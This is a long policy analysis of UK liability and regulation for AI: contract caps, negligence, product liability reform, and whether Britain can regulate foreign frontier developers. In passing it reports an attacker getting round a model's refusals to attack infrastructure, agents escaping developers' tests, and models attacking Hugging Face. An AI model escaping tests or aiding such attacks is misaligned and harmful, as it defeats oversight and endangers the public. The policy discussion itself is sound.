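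The figures are invented, but low caps are realistic. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), many customers bear the risk of what an AI agent does, often under contracts written for passive software that people controlled. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* reports that AI vendors have been reluctant to accept detailed liability for what happens further down the chain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes application developers as the "squeezed middle", because they may owe their customers more than they can recover from the model's developer.

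Banks have more bargaining power than most deployers. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use 'requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation'* recommends that financial firms consider whether a supplier's use of AI justifies stronger contractual protection. But if the Bristol firm promised to cover the whole £10 million and had only £3 million, the bank would still lose £7 million. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts reject some unreasonable exclusions, but it helps little with many international contracts.

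Low caps can be fair if both sides understand the risk. A developer that accepted unlimited liability would charge more for its model, and the bank may be better able to absorb a loss. But in this case only the developer knew about the test results. Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* reports that the government, in early findings from its own review of liability in 2024, was concerned that business users might be exposed to risks they did not fully understand.

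### Suing in negligence

Customers have no contract with the Bristol firm or the developer, so they would have to sue either of them in negligence. They would have to prove that the company they sued owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused a loss that it could have foreseen. Lavy, Munden and colleagues explain how these rules apply to AI in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in July 2026. They deal with unintended harm and conclude that existing law is flexible enough to cope. The statement does not bind the courts, which have decided very few cases on AI.

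The bank is the easiest company to sue here too. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the bank's own if the bank presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, although a clear warning that nobody reviews the answers could weaken the claim. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

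The taskforce thinks the developer of a product with a narrow purpose may owe a duty of care to the people the product affects, particularly if the developer has issued updates to address known risks. The Bristol firm might therefore owe the bank's customers a duty if they had suffered physical injury. But English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant accepted responsibility towards the claimant, and these customers have never heard of the Bristol firm.

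The developer is even better protected. According to the taskforce, the developer of a foundation model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, and almost any use could be hard to foresee because these models have so many uses. In our case, the developer could not easily call the mistakes unforeseeable, because it knew about the weakness and banks are obvious customers for a language model. But the rule on financial loss would still protect it.

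Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. However, the taskforce also acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further. For now, neither developers nor victims can be sure that courts will hold developers liable.

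Causation is easier to prove than it may seem. An expert could put the same mortgage questions to the old and new versions of the model and compare the answers. This works only if somebody has kept the old version, but a court can draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep records. If there were several causes, the claimant may have to prove only that the defendant's mistake contributed materially. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists this point among the additions to the final statement.

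The bank could also ask a court to make the other companies contribute under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but it cannot make the California developer contribute if the developer is not liable to the bank's customers. The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust, which may be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable care, and could then claim a contribution from the tool's developer. The trust is better placed than the bank because its patient was physically injured, and the developer might also be liable for that injury.

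Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute view the law much less favourably than the taskforce does. They found that it offers "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*. Both views can be partly right, because the courts may have suitable rules that are of little use to someone who lost £1,500 and would spend more than that on a lawyer.

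### Whether software is a product

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. If the model controlled a household robot that injured someone, the victim could rely on this Act. The bank's customers could not, because the Act covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, but not financial loss or discrimination. Whittaker also explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that AI supplied purely as software is unlikely to count as goods.

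The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, wants to remove the first obstacle. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. On 8 October 2026 the commission opened a consultation, and the Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out its main proposals. They would:

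- treat software and AI systems as products, however the supplier delivers them;
- presume a defect in cases where the evidence is exceptionally difficult, unless the defendant proves otherwise;
- compensate people for psychiatric harm and for lost or corrupted data;
- make online marketplaces and UK representatives of manufacturers liable in some cases;
- allow claims for harm that stays hidden for up to 25 years.

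These changes would help somebody whose AI health assistant gave dangerous advice about medicines. A bank customer who became mentally ill after the bank's assistant wrongly told her that she would lose her home might also have a claim. But the main proposals do not cover purely financial loss, so most of the £10 million would remain outside the Act. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to change the law.

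In an earlier discussion paper on AI, the commission raised the more radical possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, as companies have, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) points out that an AI system cannot currently owe anyone damages. Making a system liable in its own right would help victims only if it had money or insurance, and otherwise might let the companies behind it avoid paying.

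The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI and updates, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. According to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*, it covers only products placed on the market after that date. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The developer of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A person injured by a product containing a faulty general-purpose model could therefore sue the model's developer without having to prove negligence.

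Yet the directive would not help the bank's customers either, because it does not create liability for purely financial loss or discrimination. It covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it. That law would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault caused the harm. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the recent incidents with AI agents. Britain would have to go further than the EU has if it wanted developers to pay for faults like the one in our example.

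CMS's *Product liability reform* reports that Northern Ireland will adopt the new directive by the same deadline. Someone injured by faulty software in Belfast may then have a claim that someone with the same injury in Cardiff does not.

### The same fault in forty firms

Suppose the faulty update reaches forty British firms. Fifteen are banks and insurers regulated by the FCA, ten are medical software makers under the MHRA, eight are energy suppliers under Ofgem, and seven are recruitment firms with no sector regulator. Each firm is answerable for its own product, and its contract limits what it can recover.

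The fault would also be hard to notice. Say that it produces one seriously wrong answer in every 2,000, and each firm checks 500 answers a month. The chance that a particular firm finds no mistakes is:

(1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

About nine of the forty firms would find a serious mistake in the first month, and most of those would find only one, which they might dismiss as a glitch. Together, the firms' checks would cover 20,000 answers and find about ten serious mistakes. The developer could recognise a common fault if its customers reported their problems, and so could a regulator that received reports from every sector. No British law requires the firms to tell the developer, or the developer to warn the other firms after one complains. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute argue that deployers need a way to report problems to whichever supplier in the chain is best placed to fix them.

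A fault that appears in forty firms after the same update almost certainly comes from the model, but the developer may not be wholly responsible for each failure. Responsible AI UK, in its evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, considered a nationwide software update that causes harm. The developer would seem responsible, but an investigation might find that one user's settings had triggered the failure. Establishing this through forty separate legal cases would be slow.

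Most people harmed when a model fails inside another company's product would not sue. England restricts opt-out claims, which one person brings for everyone affected who does not opt out, to competition cases. If an energy supplier's assistant costs 10,000 customers £40 each, the total loss is £400,000, but no customer has much reason to hire a lawyer. Liability then gives the supplier and the developer too little reason to be careful, even though they could easily afford to pay.

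Negligence law would help later victims because, once a firm has told the developer about the fault, the developer can no longer say that it did not foresee the harm. But this also makes it safer for the developer not to ask about faults, unless the law requires it to keep complaints and act on them.

### A stranger who misuses the model

In the last case, no deployer is at fault. An attacker gets round the model's refusals and uses it to attack hospitals, ports and factories across Britain, all of which had sensible security. The attack causes £19 billion of damage, ten times the estimated cost to the economy of the 2025 hack of Jaguar Land Rover, according to Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. Even if the police catch the attacker, the victims will not recover that much from him.

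The developer would probably not have to pay either. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* summarises the taskforce's view that misuse by an independent criminal breaks the chain of causation. A developer might still be liable if it creates a "source of danger", for example by releasing a model without suitable safeguards when it knows the harm misuse could cause. The taskforce considers this "not impossible" but expects such cases to be rare. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable.

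The taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some customers will use its knives for violence. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because a misused model could do far more widespread damage. The comparison is also a better argument for regulation than for leaving developers alone. Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain bans the manufacture of some knives, restricts who may buy others and limits where people can carry them. These rules apply before anyone is hurt and don't depend on showing that the manufacturer was negligent.

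Politicians are starting to reconsider who should pay after cyberattacks. In October 2026 the British government promised to consult on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", building on the Law Commission's review. Martin reports that the software industry has opposed this kind of liability as a threat to innovation. A bipartisan group of US senators wants the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

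The three cases would turn out differently depending on where Parliament placed its duties:

| Case | Rules on use | Duties on developers | Duties along the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank | The bank compensates customers and bears most of the loss | The bank still compensates them, but a regulator can punish the developer for hiding its test results | The bank compensates them and can recover more from a supplier that broke its duty |
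| Forty firms | Each firm answers for its own product, and seven have no sector regulator | One regulator can order the developer to correct the model | Firms must report the fault, and the developer must warn the others and correct it |
| A stranger | Only the stranger is answerable, and he cannot pay | The developer is answerable if it did not test the model or protect it properly | The developer is answerable, and so is a host that ignored clear signs of misuse |

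The last two columns describe what Parliament could do, but a new duty would not automatically entitle anyone to compensation. Employers have general safety duties under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, yet an injured worker cannot sue for a breach of those duties and has to rely on other law. If Parliament copied that arrangement, a developer might pay a large fine to the government and nothing to the bank's customers. The new Act would have to specify who can claim, for which losses, and whether a contract can pass the cost to someone else.

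### Paying for harm and preventing it

Liability and regulation can both make a company more careful. Liability lets the company choose its own precautions and makes it pay if they fail, while regulation allows a public body to insist on precautions before anyone is harmed. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the American economist Steven Shavell thought liability worked better where companies understood their risks better than a regulator could, and where lawsuits cost less than supervising everyone. He thought regulation worked better where a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or was unlikely to be sued.

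Liability works fairly well in the bank case because the bank can afford £10 million, its customers are known, and the FCA can make it pay. With the forty firms, many victims would never sue. The stranger's case has both of the problems Shavell identified, since whoever is liable may be unable to pay for all the harm and may never be sued. Inability to pay becomes a bigger problem as the possible harm grows.

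Consider a developer with £50 billion in assets and a model that could help someone start a pandemic costing £1 trillion. Suppose that the chance of this is 2 in 1,000, and an extra safeguard would reduce it to 1 in 1,000. For society, the safeguard is worth:

0.001 × £1,000 billion = £1 billion

The developer can lose no more than it owns, so even if it were certain to be held liable, avoiding liability would be worth only:

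0.001 × £50 billion = £50 million

A £200 million safeguard would be a poor investment for the developer, even though it would be an excellent one for the public. If victims had only a one in ten chance of winning in court, which might be generous under the taskforce's view of misuse, the developer would have a legal reason to spend just £5 million. It would also have reasons to be careful that do not depend on liability, such as its reputation and the consciences of its staff.

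Compulsory insurance is one possible answer. An insurer that had to cover the damage would want to inspect the developer's safeguards and would charge less if they were good. But no insurer could pay £1 trillion, and some are already reluctant to cover smaller AI risks. The barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that American insurers had asked their regulators for permission to exclude widespread AI-related liabilities, because they could not quantify the risk.

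Another answer is for courts to add punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The extra damages would reflect the danger, and the developer would have to pay them while it still could. The testing incidents of 2026 look like suitable cases. However, some of the victims noticed nothing until the developer told them, and a developer facing huge damages would have less reason to tell them. English courts award punitive damages only in a few narrow situations, so Parliament would have to change the law.

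Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives: immunity from some claims for developers who adopt approved safeguards, and a compensation scheme that pays victims without proof of fault. Immunity would give developers certainty but remove their legal reason to do more than the approved minimum, which is a serious drawback when nobody yet knows which safeguards work. A compensation scheme would help victims quickly and could cover the bank's customers as well as the stranger's victims. It would not prevent much harm unless the more dangerous developers had to contribute more, and somebody would have to inspect their models to set the amounts.

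Nuclear law combines several of these ideas. The operator of a British nuclear site is liable for injury and damage from radiation even if it was not at fault. Victims claim from the operator rather than its suppliers, which avoids arguments about who in the supply chain made the mistake. The law caps the operator's liability and requires it to have insurance or other financial cover. Nobody can run a reactor without a licence, and inspectors can shut a reactor down, because Parliament did not expect liability alone to make reactors safe enough.

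## Whether Britain can bind developers based abroad

British inspectors can shut down a nuclear reactor because the reactor is in Britain. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and they can serve British customers from computers almost anywhere. A regulator could visit a haulage company in Cardiff that uses a model, but to regulate the model's developer in California, it would need the developer's cooperation or some way to put pressure on it. Anyone who wants to regulate general-purpose models therefore has to explain why a foreign developer would obey a British law rather than stop serving Britain.

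### Reynolds's argument

In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a British law requiring frontier models to be independently tested before release. He thought it would be counter-productive because Britain might lose access to the models (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that much of the race in AI was about competition between the United States and China. In his view, having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

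Reynolds made both a claim about what Parliament can do and a prediction about what developers would do. The claim about Parliament is wrong if he meant it literally, because Parliament can set conditions for products sold in Britain wherever they come from, as it does for cars and medicines. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that it could do the same for AI.

South Korea has already legislated on its own. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties for systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and requires large foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a representative there. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly £15,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. South Korea's example therefore doesn't show that developers would accept a strict law from a single country.

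Constantin mentions a Guardian report that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. This seems more likely than a complete withdrawal from Britain, because a developer could stop showing AISI its unreleased models without losing any British customers. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, but the developer would then have to decide whether its British sales were worth granting that access.

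### What a small market can demand

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's "market-shaping power" and China's economic weight.

The size of a market matters because much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. Suppose that testing a model and documenting the results costs £30 million, however many people use it. That is about 7p per person in the EU, which has about 450 million people, and 43p in Britain, which has about 69 million. If Britain accepted the evidence already prepared for the EU and asked for only £3 million of extra work, the British figure would fall to about 4p. This saving supports keeping British rules close to the EU's.

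Large fines could do more to drive a developer away than the cost of complying. Imagine a developer with £40 billion in worldwide revenue that makes £600 million a year in profit from Britain and would have to spend £30 million on compliance. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. If Parliament copied that figure, the developer could face a fine of £4 billion, and it would do better to leave if it thought the chance of the maximum fine in any year was higher than:

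(£600 million − £30 million) ÷ £4 billion ≈ 14%

With a limit of 3%, the EU's figure for general-purpose models, the chance would have to be about 48%. If the developer made six times as much profit in the EU as in Britain, it would stay in the EU even if it expected to pay the 3% fine every year. A penalty that works for the EU could therefore be too large for Britain, unless the regulator made very clear what would lead to a fine.

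The calculation leaves out several reasons to stay. A developer that abandoned Britain would leave 69 million potential customers to its rivals, and might worry that other countries would pass similar laws. It may also have staff in Britain. Google DeepMind, for example, began in London and still employs many researchers there. A developer could also stay but release each new model in Britain a few weeks late, or leave out a feature likely to cause legal trouble, which is mostly what developers have done in Europe.

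### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act is the best available test of Reynolds's prediction, because it places duties on the same American companies. It applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it for the authorities to deal with.

Every developer covered by these rules must publish a summary of what it trained the model on and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The Act exempts open-weight developers from the documentation duties if they release their models under a free licence, unless the models are among the most powerful.

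For the most powerful models, the Act adds duties concerning "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the economy or society. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. It must protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

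Under the Act, a developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval, so the Act is less strict than a rule banning the sale of any model until an independent tester has passed it. Reynolds objected to compulsory independent testing, so experience with the EU's rules can only partly address his objection.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

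The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over agents that had escaped from the companies' tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, even the EU's platform-level rules leave out much of what a developer does before release, and Britain would have to word its own law differently to cover the incidents of 2026.

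### Whether regulation has kept models out of Europe

The most thorough evidence on access to models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Ritchie and his co-authors also worked. The study covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

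That 7% is about 26 releases in eight years, during which Britain had no law on frontier models. GovAI found 68 delays or non-releases across both markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its rules on training models with personal data. Companies seem to have had more difficulty with images, audio and live video than with text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases.

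British users also never had to wait for the most capable model of the time, which the researchers identified using an index of capabilities. The EU waited once, in 2024, when Anthropic took 71 days to offer Claude 3 Opus there through its website, though European software companies could build products on the model from the first day.

The study's researchers inferred the reason for each delay from public sources, which may be unreliable because a company that is not ready to launch a product has an incentive to blame a regulator. Counting releases also treats a minor update like a major new model. Both problems make the effect of regulation hard to measure exactly. They weaken the finding that Britain always had the leading model less, because it does not depend on why releases were delayed.

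Individual cases show how different the reasons could be.

| Release | United States | European Union | Law usually blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | Data protection |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | AI Act |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | 25 September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Data protection |
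| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |

Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, linked the voice mode's delay to the AI Act and Apple's to the Digital Markets Act. The voice mode is the only case in the table that might support Reynolds, and only weakly. None of the AI Act's duties applied yet in autumn 2024, and OpenAI released the feature in the EU within a month, under the same law. OpenAI may have wanted time to check its legal position, but the AI Act did not prevent the release.

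Google released Bard in Britain on the same day as in the United States but later in the EU, although British and EU data protection law were almost identical. GovAI suggest that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, Britain could reduce the risk of delays by giving clear guidance early, whatever duties it imposed.

Meta was responsible for more than its share of the delays. It delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. It also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta's hostility to European regulation is therefore a poor guide to what other developers would do.

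Euronews (2026) reported the study on 3 July, a month before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The evidence covers ten months in which developers had duties but faced no penalties, and in the last five of those months no public release came late to either market. If Anthropic or OpenAI held back a model after the Commission opened an investigation, Reynolds's argument would be much stronger. So far, developers have accepted transparency and risk management duties in a large market, and nobody knows how they would respond to compulsory testing in a small one.

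### What Washington can do to British access

Britain can also lose access to a model without passing any law. GovAI researchers report that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. They think American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

The US federal government's requirements for developers are limited. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on reviewing new frontier models, and peers debating it in the Lords that week disagreed about what it did. According to Hansard, Baroness Alexander of Cleveden said the order compelled developers to submit their models. Lord Taylor of Warwick called it a framework, or clearing house, for vetting models before release, and asked the British government to go further by making its own version mandatory. Later reports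 describe the planned tests as voluntary, which supports Lord Taylor's account.

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models either. Several members have proposed bills to create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but none had become law by 4 December, according to the newsletter Transformer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, says the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because it worries about holding back development.

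Some US states have legislated anyway. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most of the leading American developers are based there. If Britain asked for copies of the same framework and incident reports, complying would cost these developers almost nothing extra, and they would have little reason to leave Britain over the requirement.

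Testing before release is harder, because a British requirement could conflict with what the American government wants, as it would have in September 2026, when AISI lost access for 17 days at the White House's request. If British law had required two weeks of AISI testing before a model could be released in Britain, British users would have waited 14 days longer than Americans for a model released in the United States on the day AISI's access resumed, and 31 days longer for one released there at the start of the pause. Parliament could shorten the wait by letting AISI rely on American test results, or by requiring access without making release depend on the outcome, but it could not order an American company to defy its own government.

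The US government could retaliate in other ways too. In December 2025 it suspended a technology agreement with Britain during wider trade disputes that included complaints about Britain's tax on large digital companies. Reynolds has to consider this pressure as well as the developers' own decisions, and it may be the better reason for caution. It favours duties that American law already imposes or that American agencies would find useful, and it is a much weaker argument against incident reporting than against a power to block a release.

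### British regulators and foreign companies

Britain already has laws that apply to foreign technology companies. The Online Safety Act covers a service based anywhere in the world if it has a significant number of British users or targets the British market. Ofcom can fine the company that runs the service. If the company still does not comply, a court can order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with it, or internet providers to block the service. Managers who withhold information from Ofcom may be committing a crime.

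Ofcom's attempts to enforce the Online Safety Act abroad have had mixed results so far. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay. 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another forum, had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that Britain could not enforce the Act against speech that was lawful in the United States. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, a pornography company based in Belize, £1 million over its age checks. Such fines are difficult to collect because courts in one country do not generally enforce another country's penalties.

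Aylo, which owns Pornhub, introduced age checks in Britain in July 2025, then closed the site to new British users from February 2026, complaining that competitors were ignoring the law. In this case, British users did lose access to a foreign service because of a British duty. The case also shows why a regulator has to pursue companies that disobey, since those that comply may otherwise leave.

The most relevant case involved a frontier developer. Ofcom opened its investigation into the Grok images on 12 January 2026, and within days X announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people. Ofcom was not the only source of pressure, since Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and California's attorney general was also investigating. But X changed its product instead of withdrawing it from Britain.

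In June 2026, Google responded to binding CMA requirements on its search business by announcing that it would change its terms worldwide to give publishers more control over how it used their work. Lord Black of Brentwood, who had an interest in the outcome as deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, told the Lords, as Hansard records, that this showed big technology companies would not flee from proportionate regulation. His example is still a good one, because the CMA achieved this in a market no larger than the one Reynolds was worried about.

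OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Google than 4chan. They sell subscriptions in Britain, have contracts with large British businesses and employ people in London. A British court could order their customers to stop paying them, which would matter far more to them than to a message board that earns little in Britain. But Google's search business is unusually profitable, and Google could not easily withhold it from Britain for a month, as a developer could with a new model.

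### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

While Reynolds was arguing against a law on testing, Parliament was considering another bill that might reach foreign developers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which require operators of services such as energy, transport and water to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. On 12 October 2026 the government announced new measures on AI risks in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later it proposed adding a clause to the bill.

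Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, believes the clause would let ministers regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. On her reading, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect them, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, and could punish those that did not comply. She objects that ministers introduced such a power at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about one day to examine it.

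Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more limited purpose, which is to help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and make further regulations before settling the details. The package would also limit information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. Britain could therefore pass what it learned from an American developer to American agencies.

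Smith was writing an opinion piece against the clause, so she had reason to emphasise its widest possible effect. But the two accounts are compatible, since a government can take a broad power for a narrow purpose. If ministers could act only after an incident, they could have demanded records from OpenAI after its models attacked Hugging Face, provided the attack had enough connection with Britain, but they could not have insisted on seeing the models beforehand. If Smith is right that ministers could order tests at any time, the clause would provide much of the statutory access that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found missing, at least for cyber risks.

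The bill also contains an older route to developers. Clause 12 would let regulators designate "critical suppliers" to the organisations that the NIS Regulations cover. Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in February 2026 that these were suppliers so important that a failure in their systems could seriously affect people and businesses across society and the economy (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2026)). He had in mind cases such as Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. A cyberattack on the company in 2024 led to thousands of cancelled appointments.

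Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come within the law as a critical supplier. That would depend on what the company used it for. If an electricity network relied on a model to balance supply and demand, its regulator might well consider the developer critical, but it would not if the model only drafted press releases. As the government originally drafted the bill, a critical supplier also had to supply the organisation directly. Under that wording, a developer might escape designation if its model reached the network through a software firm like the one in Bristol, or if it had published an open-weight model and never dealt with the network.

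Peers were not sure how far the bill extended to AI. In August, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its definition of a relevant digital service, which already included search engines. They explained in the amendment papers published by the UK Parliament that they wanted to find out whether the definition covered generative models and AI agents. Peers often propose such amendments to make a minister clarify a bill.

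The critical supplier power applies only when a particular organisation uses the model for something important, so it is not platform-level regulation. The October clause may be platform-level regulation, though a narrow kind. If ministers could order a developer to test a model without first showing that an essential service relied on it, the duty would attach to the model whatever people later did with it. But cybersecurity powers would not help regulators find out whether a model marks down mothers who apply for jobs, and would be an odd basis for testing whether it helps people make biological weapons.

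Smith's reading of the clause is hard to reconcile with what Reynolds told the BBC. A discretionary power burdens developers less than a duty to have every model tested, and ministers could reassure them that they would rarely use it. But a developer deciding whether to stay in Britain would have to consider what a future minister might do. If the government thinks developers will accept the clause, it has some reason to think they would also accept a carefully limited duty.

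The bill was not yet law in late November. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on the 24th, and on the 28th Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill's rules as proposals. Both Houses have to agree on the same text before the bill can receive royal assent. Even then, its effect on AI developers would depend largely on the later regulations.

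### Developers with nothing to lose in Britain

All these methods work best against a company that wants British customers. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who may earn nothing from British downloads. If such a developer refused a British order to submit its next model for testing, a fine would be almost impossible to collect, and blocking one website would not remove the copies on others. Reynolds's worry about access does not apply here, because British users could still get the model whether or not its developer obeyed.

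A strict British law could therefore bind the American companies that already cooperate with AISI but not developers that never have. It might also send customers to those developers. If the law delayed a closed model's British release by six weeks, a software firm in a hurry could switch to an open-weight model that nobody had tested.

Parliament could reduce this problem by placing some duties on companies within its reach. It could require cloud hosts that serve British customers to offer only models whose developers had provided test results or allowed AISI to examine the models. For a public open-weight model, AISI's own tests would be enough, so a host would not need a Chinese developer's cooperation. Parliament could also let the FCA prohibit banks from using untested models for important decisions. A foreign developer that ignored British fines might take more notice if every British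 bank asked for the same proof of testing before signing a contract.

This would be platform-level regulation enforced through hosts and deployers. It would have the drawback the Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to, because smaller companies could again bear the consequences of a developer's choices. The Leeds firm might have to rebuild its hiring tool because a company it had never dealt with had refused to answer a letter from AISI. A public list of models that met the requirements would at least save the firm from investigating each developer itself. It would not stop a fraudster from running an unlisted model on his own computer, though the police could still arrest him if he was in Britain.
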